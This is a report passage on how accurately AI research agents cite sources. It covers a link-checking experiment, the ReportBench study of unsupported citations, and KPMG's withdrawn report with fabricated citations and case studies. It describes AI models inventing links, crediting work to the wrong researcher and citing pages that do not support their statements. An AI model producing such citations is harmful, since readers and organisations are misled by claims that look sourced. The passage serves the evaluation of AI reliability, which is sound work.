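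Models can also remove broken links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, and report that the share of broken links fell from 5–16% to less than 1%. They also list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, a figure that may be higher because it includes links the model proposed and later dropped. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. The experiment tested only whether pages open, so a model would pass even if it replaced a dead link with a working page about something else.

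#### Sources that say something else

In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked whether cited pages support the statements attached to them. They had agents write reports on the topics of 100 published survey papers, then used a model to compare each cited statement with its source. In July 2025, 78.9% of the statements from OpenAI's research agent matched their sources, as did 72.9% of those from Google's. That leaves about 19 unsupported statements in each OpenAI report and 26 in each Google report.

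Some of these mismatches involve invented links. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, cited a nonexistent page for a system that counts bus passengers. In another mismatch, OpenAI's agent described a training method accurately and linked to the right paper, but credited it to a researcher named Kulkarni, who had written a different paper on the same subject and wasn't an author of this one. Someone checking only whether the method was real would have missed the error.

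The reports also cited far fewer sources than the survey papers, which averaged 153. OpenAI's agent cited about 10 per report and Google's about 32, and each found less than 4% of the surveys' sources. Li and colleagues treat this figure as secondary because many of those sources support the same points.

#### Sources that don't justify the conclusion

None of these studies measures how often an accurate citation fails to justify the conclusion. For example, an agent could correctly cite a trial in which the DASH diet lowered blood pressure and then conclude that the diet prevents heart attacks. The link would work and the page would report the result, but a trial that measured only blood pressure can't show how many people later had heart attacks. ReportBench would count the statement about blood pressure as a match. SciConBench might catch the unsupported conclusion, but only because Cochrane's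 reviewers had already considered the question.

#### The KPMG report

In June 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found errors in a report about AI agents that the accounting firm KPMG had published the previous October. Only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. The report also made false claims about how UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London used AI. All four organisations disputed these claims, and the Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. KPMG removed the report from its websites and said it was investigating. It also said it expects staff to check AI content against independent sources (The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

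GPTZero called 40 of the citation titles fake, but according to Enterprise DNA, a company that sells AI training and services, 28 of those citations gave reworded titles or invented details for real sources. If so, at most 12 cited something that didn't exist. A reader who searched for one of the 28 might have found the real source and assumed that the citation merely had a typing error.

GPTZero suspects that careless use of AI search caused the errors, but people at KPMG published them, and the report stayed online for about eight months. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns that both people and AI systems reuse reports from large consulting firms because they treat them as credible. During those months, a research agent could have accurately cited KPMG for a false claim about the NHS. The link would have worked and the page would have contained the claim, so the agent could have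 discovered the error only by checking a source other than KPMG.
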